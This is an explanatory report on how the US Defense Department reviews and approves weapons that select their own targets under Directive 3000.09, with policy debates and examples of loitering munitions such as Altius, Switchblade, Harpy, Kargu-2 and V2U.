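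Each service has its own weapon safety boards. Engineers use a Pentagon standard, MIL-STD-882E, to rate each hazard by how bad the result could be and how likely it is over the life of the equipment. An accidental launch that could kill somebody belongs in the worst severity category. Its likelihood then determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. On the standard's example scale, a chance of one in 1,000 or more makes the risk "high", and only the service's top acquisition official can accept it. Between one in 1,000 and one in a million, the risk is "serious", and the executive in charge of a group of programmes decides. Below one in a million, the drone's programme manager may accept it.

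In the earlier example, two barriers each fail once in 10,000 demands. A drone that faces ten demands a day for five years faces about 18,000 in all. If the barriers are fully independent, the chance of an accidental release over the drone's life is about one in 5,500, which is a serious risk. If 1% of each barrier's failures have a shared cause, the chance is nearly 2%, which is a high risk. A more senior official must then sign because of a flaw that testing each barrier separately would not reveal.

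In the legal review, lawyers decide whether armed forces could lawfully use the weapon at all. Most countries must do this under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 also requires a review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the Defense Department plans to buy or modify.

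The lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether its users can aim it at a military target. A laser-guided missile that already arms helicopters should pass easily, and they can reuse most of the earlier review. Their approval doesn't make any particular strike lawful, since a commander can still fire an approved missile at a hospital.

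After engineers have shown that the design works, ordinary crews use the drone in conditions as close to war as testers can arrange. This operational testing should reveal limits such as the one the 9/11 Commission found in the Predator's planned armament, which could not have hit a moving vehicle.

The newly armed drone does not need approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09, because a person still selects each truck. Someone only has to record that the drone belongs to an exempt class, once before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones, so it does not cover the missile.

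### Adding software that selects targets

The new software changes nothing that a photographer could see, but it brings back every review the missile went through and adds another.

| Review | The drone gets a laser-guided missile | The drone gets software that selects trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon safety | Yes, of the missile, its mounting and the command path | Yes, of what the software can set off and what would stop it |
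| Legal review | Yes, though lawyers can reuse the missile's earlier review | Yes, of how the software picks targets, and where |
| Operational testing | Yes, with ordinary crews in realistic conditions | Yes, including new terrain and enemy deception |
| Senior approval under Directive 3000.09 | No, only a written record that the drone is exempt | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

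Safety engineers examine most closely the software that can cause a disaster before a person could step in, and their standard calls for them to analyse its code. This works poorly for image-recognition software because what it has learned is stored in millions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

The lawyers can no longer rely on the missile's old review either, because whether the missile hits an army truck or a civilian van now depends on the software, the road and perhaps the season. They might find the new mode lawful on a desert road that only the army uses but unlawful in a town, and approve it only for the desert.

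By the rule of thumb from the Fury's missile test, testers need about 300 encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident that the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for an army truck less than once in 100 encounters. Good results in the desert are weak evidence of how the software will perform in snow, so testing on five kinds of terrain would take about 1,500 encounters. The Department of Defense also wants tests against an adversary who adapts, for instance by hiding trucks under nets or building decoys.

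The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the new mode before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and military planners supports the officials.

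Before development, the officials mostly review plans and designs. They check that commanders will be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, that the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. Before fielding, they require results from the contractor and the Air Force showing that trained operators understand the controls and that programmers can correct bad behaviour quickly. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way crews use the weapon.

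The timing of these reviews leaves two gaps. For most programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so a company can build and demonstrate a prototype that selects its own targets before any of the three officials has considered it. The definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to try autonomous systems in combat where possible, and an attack on a real enemy could count as both an experiment and operational use. The sensible reading is that such an attack needs approval, because the people under attack are not taking part in an exercise, but an official in a hurry could read the definition differently.

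### Which changes reopen a review

An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. If they approved the drone for attacks on army trucks in open desert, using it in a city changes the environment, and using it against motorcycles changes the target. If the enemy starts painting army trucks to look like ambulances, the expected countermeasures have changed, even though the drone itself is the same.

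"Substantially" is hard to apply because the department does not define it. Small software updates can add up to a large change. If each update alters how the software treats a random 3% of the vehicles it sees, 20 updates will change its treatment of about 46% of them at least once. In principle, the directive guards against this by requiring officials to compare the weapon with the version they approved, not last month's. That comparison is only useful if somebody has kept the approved version and its test results.

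The other reviews are easier to trigger again. Any modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon requires legal review. Changes made after initial operational testing need enough testing to ensure they haven't damaged critical safety features. A new operating state, the directive's term for the status a system is in, needs its own tests. If engineers change how the system moves between states, for example by letting a jammed drone regain permission to engage sooner, testers may have to retest the whole system.

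Programmers now write some of these changes with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats code from AI tools as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and development teams must record which models they used. These rules cover how programmers write the code, but a carefully written change can still make a drone target the wrong trucks.

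### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the words "in the loop", and a weapon can meet this standard even if nobody approves individual shots.

Pentagon officials have made this mistake too. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini claimed that a human must authorise each engagement. In 2026, a department official made much the same mistake in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That doesn't describe practice accurately either, since American warships have for decades carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without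 anyone approving each engagement.

In configuration (d), a commander makes the judgment before the flight. The commander chooses the ten-kilometre stretch of road and the forty minutes, limits the targets to army trucks, and considers who else is likely to be on the road. A commander who knows the road well and understands the software may judge better than a tired operator with four seconds to decide. Otherwise, the commander has approved attacks on vehicles that nobody has considered.

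The directive requires a weapon that cannot keep to its limits of time and area to break off the attack or ask an operator, so that it stays within what the commander decided. If a drone has a forty-minute limit and finds a truck with ten seconds left, but its missile needs thirty seconds to arrive, it must let the truck go or, if its link is working, ask for more time. A drone out of contact can only break off the attack, which is one reason testers should examine this function under jamming.

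If a family drives onto the road during the forty minutes and the software misidentifies their vehicle as an army truck, the duty doesn't protect them, because the attack would be within every limit. Their protection depends on how well the software identifies trucks and on whether the commander should have expected families there.

### Four exemptions and a waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need senior approval, though safety, legal and testing rules still apply to them.

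1. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which their owners intend them to work autonomously.
2. So are weapons that defend a base with people on it, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones.
3. Supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, again only against materiel.
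4. The last group uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a radio jammer does.

The defensive exemptions exist because there is often no time for a person to consider each target. A missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives 20 seconds after radar detects it six kilometres away. If three arrive together, a crew that needs eight seconds to consider each one can deal with two, and the third hits. The risk to bystanders is also lower when a weapon shoots only at objects flying towards a base, although a Patriot battery killed two British airmen in 2003.

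None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets for lethal force. They also exclude the truck-hunting drone, since it is used to attack. The same aircraft could be exempt while it defends a base against a mass drone attack under supervision, but need senior approval before it is sent to hunt trucks.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to announce one. A waiver doesn't remove the services' separate duties to test their weapons and have lawyers review them, so a drone rushed to war should still go through both.

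### What the critics object to

The main complaint is that the meaning of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is unclear. The policy's glossary defines 17 terms, including "operator" and "failure", but not this phrase, which is the policy's central requirement. A commander who studies each shot for an hour before approving it and one who sends a drone to search a wide area for targets for a day could both claim to have met the standard.

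The American government has replied, in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Missile defence supports this, because requiring a person to approve every shot would get the crew killed, while a rule loose enough to protect them would be reckless for a drone that hunts trucks.

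That is a good reason not to write one rule for all weapons, but it doesn't explain why the department has not published a rule for each kind. The officials must have decided what was appropriate for every system they approved. They do not publish those decisions, so an ally, a manufacturer or a voter cannot find out how they have applied the standard. Congress gets somewhat more information because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department must report to it periodically until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

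The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. The CIA has run its own campaign of drone strikes, and if it acquired a drone that selected its own targets, the directive would not require a senior review. The presidential policies on strikes outside war zones limit whom an agency may attack and specify who must approve a strike, but they do not cover how a weapon's software chooses targets. The CIA has flown the same types of aircraft as the Air Force, so it could probably learn a good deal from the military's tests, though not about a weapon that it bought or modified for itself.

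### The overdue revision

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the June memorandum also known as NSPM-11, required the department to update the directive within 90 days, a period that ended on 3 September. The secretary must then review the directive every year.

By early December the department had not published a new version, and no press coverage had reported one. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update and kept it private. The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the memorandum ordered a classified annex for sensitive issues by the same September deadline. Keeping a change from Congress would be harder, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, according to the Congressional Research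 Service.

The memorandum specifies little of the update's content. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and fit the administration's wider policy. That policy calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, testing rigorously, and ensuring that no supplier can switch off a system the military depends on. Officials could cite this policy to support either a shorter senior review or a stricter one.

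Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth over the summer to ask what the department was considering, and had received no answer when NOTUS published its article. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. Reliability is much of what matters in a weapon, but a reliable drone can still hit the wrong trucks if its target profile is too broad.

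If the rules change each year, the Air Force could start developing the truck-hunting drone under one standard and apply to field it under another, because development may take years. Still, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said that a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, which is a fair argument for frequent updates.

### Faster reviews and fewer reviewers

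While the directive is pending, Hegseth has changed the reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. His memo of 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, ExecutiveGov reports. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the rest of the paperwork continues.

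Some of this is sensible. If the Army has already shown that an interceptor doesn't go off in its launcher, the Navy gains little by repeating the test, unless it plans to fire the weapon from a ship. The treatment of refusals is more questionable. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force that Hegseth created in 2025, and the department treats delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. ExecutiveGov's account mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. A reviewer with ten days to decide a doubtful case will find it easier to approve the request than to reject it.

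The memo matters more because Directive 3000.09 exempts some weapons from senior approval. A supervised weapon that defends a staffed base against a mass drone attack doesn't need that approval, even if it selects its own targets. The only checks on it are safety, legal and testing reviews, and Hegseth wants to speed up the safety and legal ones. The memo does not change the rules on when crews may use these weapons.

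Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. According to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), finished legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The earlier version had named a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems, who was also to help coordinate a review before fielding. The corrected memo drops the sentence about that review. The Pentagon did not explain the change, which may only reflect an office that did not work out as planned.

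Reviews also depend on having enough people to do them. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published for Congress on 14 October 2026, covers how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The department had 378 uses of AI on record in February. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

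The six projects that found risks may be in better shape than the other four, because good teams find risks. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Ten projects are also too few to describe all 378. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about one in eight to three in four.

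The Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A council meant to help the services with these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations to fix the staffing and define the council's job, but it had carried out neither by 22 October.

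Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal instruction. The rules for weapons are stricter. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2022 plan, and before an autonomous weapon is fielded, senior reviewers must verify that a monitoring regime exists. An official who answered "don't know" about monitoring should not get an autonomous weapon through that review. But the department has carried out only about half of the plan that reviewers measure weapons against.

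### What Congress could write into law

The department wrote Directive 3000.09 and can change it. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put a version of the senior review into law. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify autonomous weapons before prototyping, which would close the gap before formal development. The under secretary would verify them again before fielding, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Each verification would last three years. Weapons that the department had exempted under the old directive would also need a review, unless one of the bill's own exceptions covered them.

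Giving the decision to one official would create a conflict of interest. The Pentagon's chief AI office has reported to the same under secretary since August 2025, so the person in charge of spreading AI through the department would also judge whether an AI weapon was ready. The existing review includes the under secretary for policy, who has no programme to defend. Two reviewers with different interests are more likely to catch a mistake because they are less likely to overlook the same things.

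The bill also defines levels of human judgment, but it bases them on the risk to life if the weapon fails. Level 1 means little or no risk, and Level 2 means moderate or high risk. The truck-hunting drone would be Level 2. The definition does not specify whether its commander must approve each truck, watch the video or only draw a box on a map, and the review procedure is the same for both levels.

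Weapons without continuous human monitoring could be exempt from the bill's requirements if the secretary found them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. There is a serious argument for this exception, because software might one day make fewer mistakes than people do. But the committees' power to object may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule the executive through the vote of one chamber, so a president could treat a committee's objection as advice.

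The bill's ban on using lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment would still cover even exempt weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill has a similar ban, but the committee did not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" either. Its version would also ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS. Putting the human judgment standard in law would prevent a defence secretary from deleting it alone. Horowitz is relaxed about the directive but favours a law on human judgment for this kind of reason.

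The committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June, but on 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 on opening debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July. On 17 November, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the bill for Hegseth's new command as uncertain, which suggests that the text was still not settled.

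If Congress does not pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the proposal, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. The proposal could therefore return in next year's defence bill, which he would be in charge of drafting.

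## When software may choose the target

Under Directive 3000.09, a drone generally needs the senior review if it selects its own targets, but not if its operator selects them. The same drone can fall into either group, depending on how its crew sets it up before take-off. Britain's armed forces minister recently argued that there must be a human in the loop, and that it must be possible to take the human out when required. Together, these requirements describe a drone with two modes.

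### Altius and Switchblade

Crews can launch Anduril's small Altius drones from a tube on the ground or on a helicopter. Some carry only sensors, but the 600M and 700M are loitering munitions, and the 700M has a 33-pound (15 kg) warhead. When Anduril introduced both in October 2022, it claimed that Altius had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike" and target recognition, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*.

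Anduril told The War Zone for *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) that, in practice, an operator makes the key decisions, including ordering each strike once the system has identified a target. Onboard software then manages the rest. In a 2023 demonstration, one soldier sent out an unarmed Altius to search for signals and an armed one to attack. When the drones found a surface-to-air missile site, the soldier marked it as hostile and authorised the strike, and the software sent the unarmed drone to inspect the damage.

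When an operator orders each strike, the Altius is semi-autonomous. But Just Security points out that Anduril has also marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Anduril has stated directly that an operator orders each strike, which is fairly good evidence. There is less evidence that the design could strike without that order. It comes largely from marketing, and "coordinated strike" may only mean that several drones time their dives together after a person has given the order.

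In Anduril's software for larger combat drones, the difference between a drone that must ask permission to fire and one that need not may be a single setting. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*, mission planners draw a boundary for the drones to patrol, choose from ready-made behaviours, and can require the drones to ask permission before engaging. In a simulation, the software asked an engineer for permission to intercept an approaching aircraft, and asked again before engaging one that had entered a no-fly zone. If asking permission is an option that planners select, they can presumably leave it unselected. The drone would then be in configuration (d), with the same airframe, software and missile. For the YFQ-44A, Anduril says it is making sure a human can make the final decision on targets, according to Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's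 History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*.

In an interview with one of Anduril's investors, the company's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, described drones that would find threats and ask a person whether to engage (George and Schimpf, 2025, *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril*). He also said he did not want to "design anything that precludes more advanced forms of this over time". He would start with predictable automation and add more as trust grows, and he considers how far to go a policy question to settle with the military. He added that nobody wants AI deciding who lives and dies.

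The Switchblade 600, a 50-pound (23 kg) loitering munition that can fly for more than 40 minutes, was initially under tighter human control. Its maker, AeroVironment (2020), announced it with a "required man-in-the-loop arming sequence" and a wave-off feature, which lets the operator cancel an attack within seconds of impact and then attack the same target or another. In earlier versions, according to Just Security, an operator mostly flew the drone and gave up control only for the final dive. If the link failed, the guidance could still pursue the target the operator had selected.

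The Switchblade remains semi-autonomous if it loses its link, because a person chose the target. But the operator needs a working link to wave it off. At its top speed of 185 km/h, the drone covers the last 500 metres in about ten seconds. If jamming cuts the link at that point and a bus then pulls up beside the target, the operator cannot stop the strike, even if they see or guess the danger.

AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2* describes software on the newer version that "autonomously detects and classifies" people, vehicles, aircraft and ships. The company calls this both "automatic" and "aided" target recognition, and "aided" suggests that a person uses the result. An AeroVironment representative quoted in Warrior Maven's *Tank-Destroying Switchblade Drone Now More Lethal, Multi-Domain* said that a human identifies and selects the target and the control system does the rest. A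 drone that can recognise a tank and steer into it has most of what an autonomous weapon needs, so the operator's selection between those two steps matters a great deal. Wahid Nawabi, AeroVironment's chief executive, told Breaking Defense that the company was aiming for autonomy across the whole mission, which could still include a person who approves the attack.

### Harpy, Kargu-2 and V2U

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. A crew launches it from the ground, and it can circle an area for up to nine hours, diving on any radar whose signal it recognises. It has to wait because radar crews often switch off their sets to avoid such attacks. Nobody selects the individual radar, so the Harpy fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and its maker calls it one. Bode and Watts (2023) surveyed 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering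 Munitions and Unpredictability*, and they caution that it is unclear whether armed forces have ever fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

Because the Harpy targets radar signals, it also protects bystanders better than a drone using image recognition would. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told The Verge that a child won't be carrying a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Airports and civilian ships do have radars, so this protection depends on how well the Harpy distinguishes between radar signals.

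The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described an offensive a year earlier in which government forces drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the passage.

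Many news outlets reported this as the first time a robot had hunted people by itself, which is more than the panel said. The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. "Remotely engaged" fits a drone with a pilot on the ground, and "programmed" describes how somebody had set up the weapons, not what they did. But "find" suggests a weapon that looks for its target after launch, which is more than a Switchblade does when it loses its link. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) calls the incident a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the battle, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

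The manufacturer's statements don't settle the question. STM had advertised that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", and KPBS (2021) described it as a drone that can be operated either autonomously or manually. After the UN report, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported, and said that an operator was meant to carry out the whole strike. A drone maker has reason to exaggerate what its software can do and, after bad publicity, to play it down. Kallenborn noted that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", so witnesses on the ground could not have told which way it was being used.

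The evidence on Russia's V2U, which appeared over Ukraine in February 2025, is better because Ukraine has recovered the wreckage. Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR or GUR) found an Nvidia computer module on a Chinese circuit board. The agency claims that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U flies in groups of two to about six, and Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist, has described attacks that suggest the drones work together. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* describes software that compares camera images with stored images of tanks, rocket launchers and other valuable equipment, as far as 60 km behind the front.

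The two main accounts of the V2U disagree about whether a pilot can control it remotely. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the drone is "likely" fully autonomous, partly because Ukrainian analysts found none of the communication parts an operator would need. But *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, a Ukrainian news report on the GUR's findings, describes a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that lets a pilot fly the drone over the mobile phone network. Both could be right if Russia changed the design between batches, and CSIS writes that Russia keeps revising how it uses the drone.

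The modem matters because a drone with no link cannot request a person's approval. If the V2U has no link and hits moving vehicles deep behind the front, software must be choosing them, but if it has a link, a person might be choosing some or all of them. The same doubt applies to the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike of July 2026, because wreckage can show which parts a drone carried but not whether a person or software chose the target. Nearly all the V2U evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless but also a strong interest in getting the technical details right, since its soldiers have to defeat the drone.

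| System | Can it select its own targets? | Has it done so in combat? |
|---|---|---|
| Altius | Plausible, mainly from marketing | Its maker says an operator orders each strike |
| Switchblade 600 | Not in early versions; Block 2 can recognise targets | Operators have selected the targets |
| Harpy | Yes, strong evidence; its maker calls it autonomous | Unclear |
| Kargu-2 | Probably, though its maker denies it | Weak evidence: one ambiguous passage |
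| V2U | Probably, from recovered parts | Fairly good evidence, nearly all of it Ukrainian |

### What Russia and Ukraine use in 2026

CSIS contradicts itself in its mid-2026 paper on autonomy. It states that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest, but later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". A careful reading is that Russia flies at least one drone that probably chooses its own targets, and that such drones are a small part of the war. Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types, and most still need a pilot.

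More limited software is common. CSIS describes target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the operator's part in an attack often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from impact. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust course and prioritise targets after losing the signal.

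Claims about new weapons often go beyond the evidence. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* traces both sides' growing work on drones with machine vision back to mid-2023, and its title fairly summarizes the situation in June 2025. Around then, the Ukrainian general Klochkov claimed that the MS001, a new version of Russia's Shahed attack drone, identifies targets by itself. He was also complaining about slow Ukrainian procurement, which gave him a reason to stress the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the MS001 carries a thermal camera and the same kind of Nvidia module as the V2U. It also has a radio modem, so the same doubt applies.

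Just Security has found no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and it reads the Pentagon's directive as not currently authorising one. The Pentagon has not directly said that it uses none.

### Why armed forces want this mode

Carey argues that approving every attack requires a working link, enough time and enough of an operator's attention, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front where movement is close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts the link. Some crews avoid the jamming by using drones that trail an optical fibre, which can't be jammed, but the fibre can snag or break, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

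The shortage of pilots would remain even if radio links never failed. In 2022 the US Army launched four waves of seven Altius drones under a single operator. Suppose all 28 are in the air, each finds a possible target every ten minutes, and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one. The operator would spend 560 of every 600 seconds judging targets. At 30 seconds each, the targets found in ten minutes would take 14 minutes to judge, so some would escape or the operator would start approving them without looking properly. An army that wants one person to command dozens of drones therefore has to hire more people to judge targets, accept worse judgements or let software make some of them.

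Speed matters most in defence. Schimpf said that shooting down drones often takes three people today, one at the radar, one at the camera and one who fires, who have only minutes to respond. Speed matters less in an attack because a parked tank will usually still be there after a 20-second conversation, although a drone that has to circle while it waits is easier to shoot down.

### One error in many copies

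When software selects targets, every aircraft that runs it can make the same mistake. Suppose 200 drone crews each come across one civilian vehicle, and each crew has a 2% chance of mistaking it for an army truck. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four crews will get it wrong, and more than ten almost never will. Now suppose software also has a 2% error rate across the country, but all its errors come from always mistaking one model of delivery van for an army truck. It would make no mistakes in most places, but near a depot where those vans are 40% of the traffic, 200 drones that each came across one vehicle would make about 80. The software and the crews would still score the same on a test that reports only the average error rate.

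Identical copies also have an advantage, since programmers can correct the fault in every drone at once, while retraining 200 crews takes months. Finding the fault may be difficult, though, because a drone that attacks out of contact may send back no pictures and is destroyed in the attack.

The human decision also moves earlier, to the launch and the choice of area and period, as in configuration (d). Brennan Deveraux, a US Army researcher, thinks the debate pays too little attention to these earlier choices. In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), he argues that the Pentagon should train and certify the people who plan such missions, and specify what a commander must do before launch. Planners would work through a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and units would report accidents to a shared database, as they do in aviation. He argues that if a certified staff has properly planned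 a lawful attack, that is enough human judgement for the launch. He also warns against reserving the power to launch for needlessly senior commanders.

His proposal fills a gap, because Directive 3000.09 regulates the development of autonomous weapons in much more detail than their use. Its weak point is how long a decision made at launch stays valid. Suppose one civilian vehicle passes along the truck's road every five hours on average. The chance that at least one appears is about 12% in a forty-minute mission and about 83% over the nine hours that a Harpy can circle, even if the software and the commander's care are the same. Deveraux cites mines as a precedent for weapons that act without direct supervision, but most countries have banned anti-personnel mines because people walk into minefields long after the decision to lay them.

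### When the tanks have scattered

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" selected by an operator. A Just Security article tests this rule with the example of scattered tanks. It calls it uncertain whether a swarm that arrives 20 minutes after the sighting may search for the tanks one by one, even inside the original area.

A tank moving across country at 20 km/h travels nearly 7 km in 20 minutes, so the ten tanks the commander saw in one field could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. If that circle also contains five tanks of the same model from another unit, which are hard to tell apart from the first ten on camera, one in three of the tanks the swarm finds will not be from the formation the operator selected.

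The other five are probably lawful targets too, so hitting them is unlikely to be a war crime. The greater danger is to civilians. When the tanks stood in an open field, the commander could reasonably expect few civilian casualties. If an approved tank has since driven into a village and parked beside a house, attacking it there could be unlawful. Identifying the tank correctly doesn't solve this, because the commander approved an attack in the field and nobody has assessed the risk to civilians near the house.

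The simplest remedy is for another drone to keep the formation in view until the swarm arrives, so that an operator can cancel the attack on any tank that enters the village. If that is impossible, the approval could expire once the tanks have had time to leave the area the commander assessed. If that area extends one kilometre around the field, a tank can leave it in three minutes, so a swarm that takes 20 minutes to arrive would need new approval. A swarm with no link to request it would have to turn away.

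An army that finds this too restrictive can let the swarm search the area for any tank of that kind. The software is then choosing the targets, so the army should treat the swarm as an autonomous weapon and carry out the senior review this requires. Stretching the definition of a group would let the army avoid the review while doing the same thing. It would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, since the commander could deny having approved the attack near the house.

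The definition works better at sea. Ships in a flotilla can scatter too, but they have no houses to hide behind, and there may be few similar vessels within range.

### Maps that limit autonomy

Carey proposes dealing with the lost link by setting limits on autonomy that vary by location. Testers would rate how reliably each system can carry out a given task, such as finding and attacking tanks unaided. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each one, and limit how much autonomy is allowed there and for how long.

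In a map cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could choose and attack its own targets during the permitted period. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and others would need direct human control. The crew loads the map before launch. Without any signal from the ground, the drone changes its own permission state when it crosses a cell boundary and drops to its most restrictive mode when the period expires. It stays in that mode until somebody loads a new map.

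Armies already use areas where firing is forbidden, or freely allowed for a set time, so Carey's proposal adds a category to maps that staff officers know how to draw. It also leaves a record. If a drone hits a family, investigators can ask who classified the cell, what that person knew, and whether the drone's rating was justified. Those questions are easier to answer than what an operator was thinking while watching four seconds of video.

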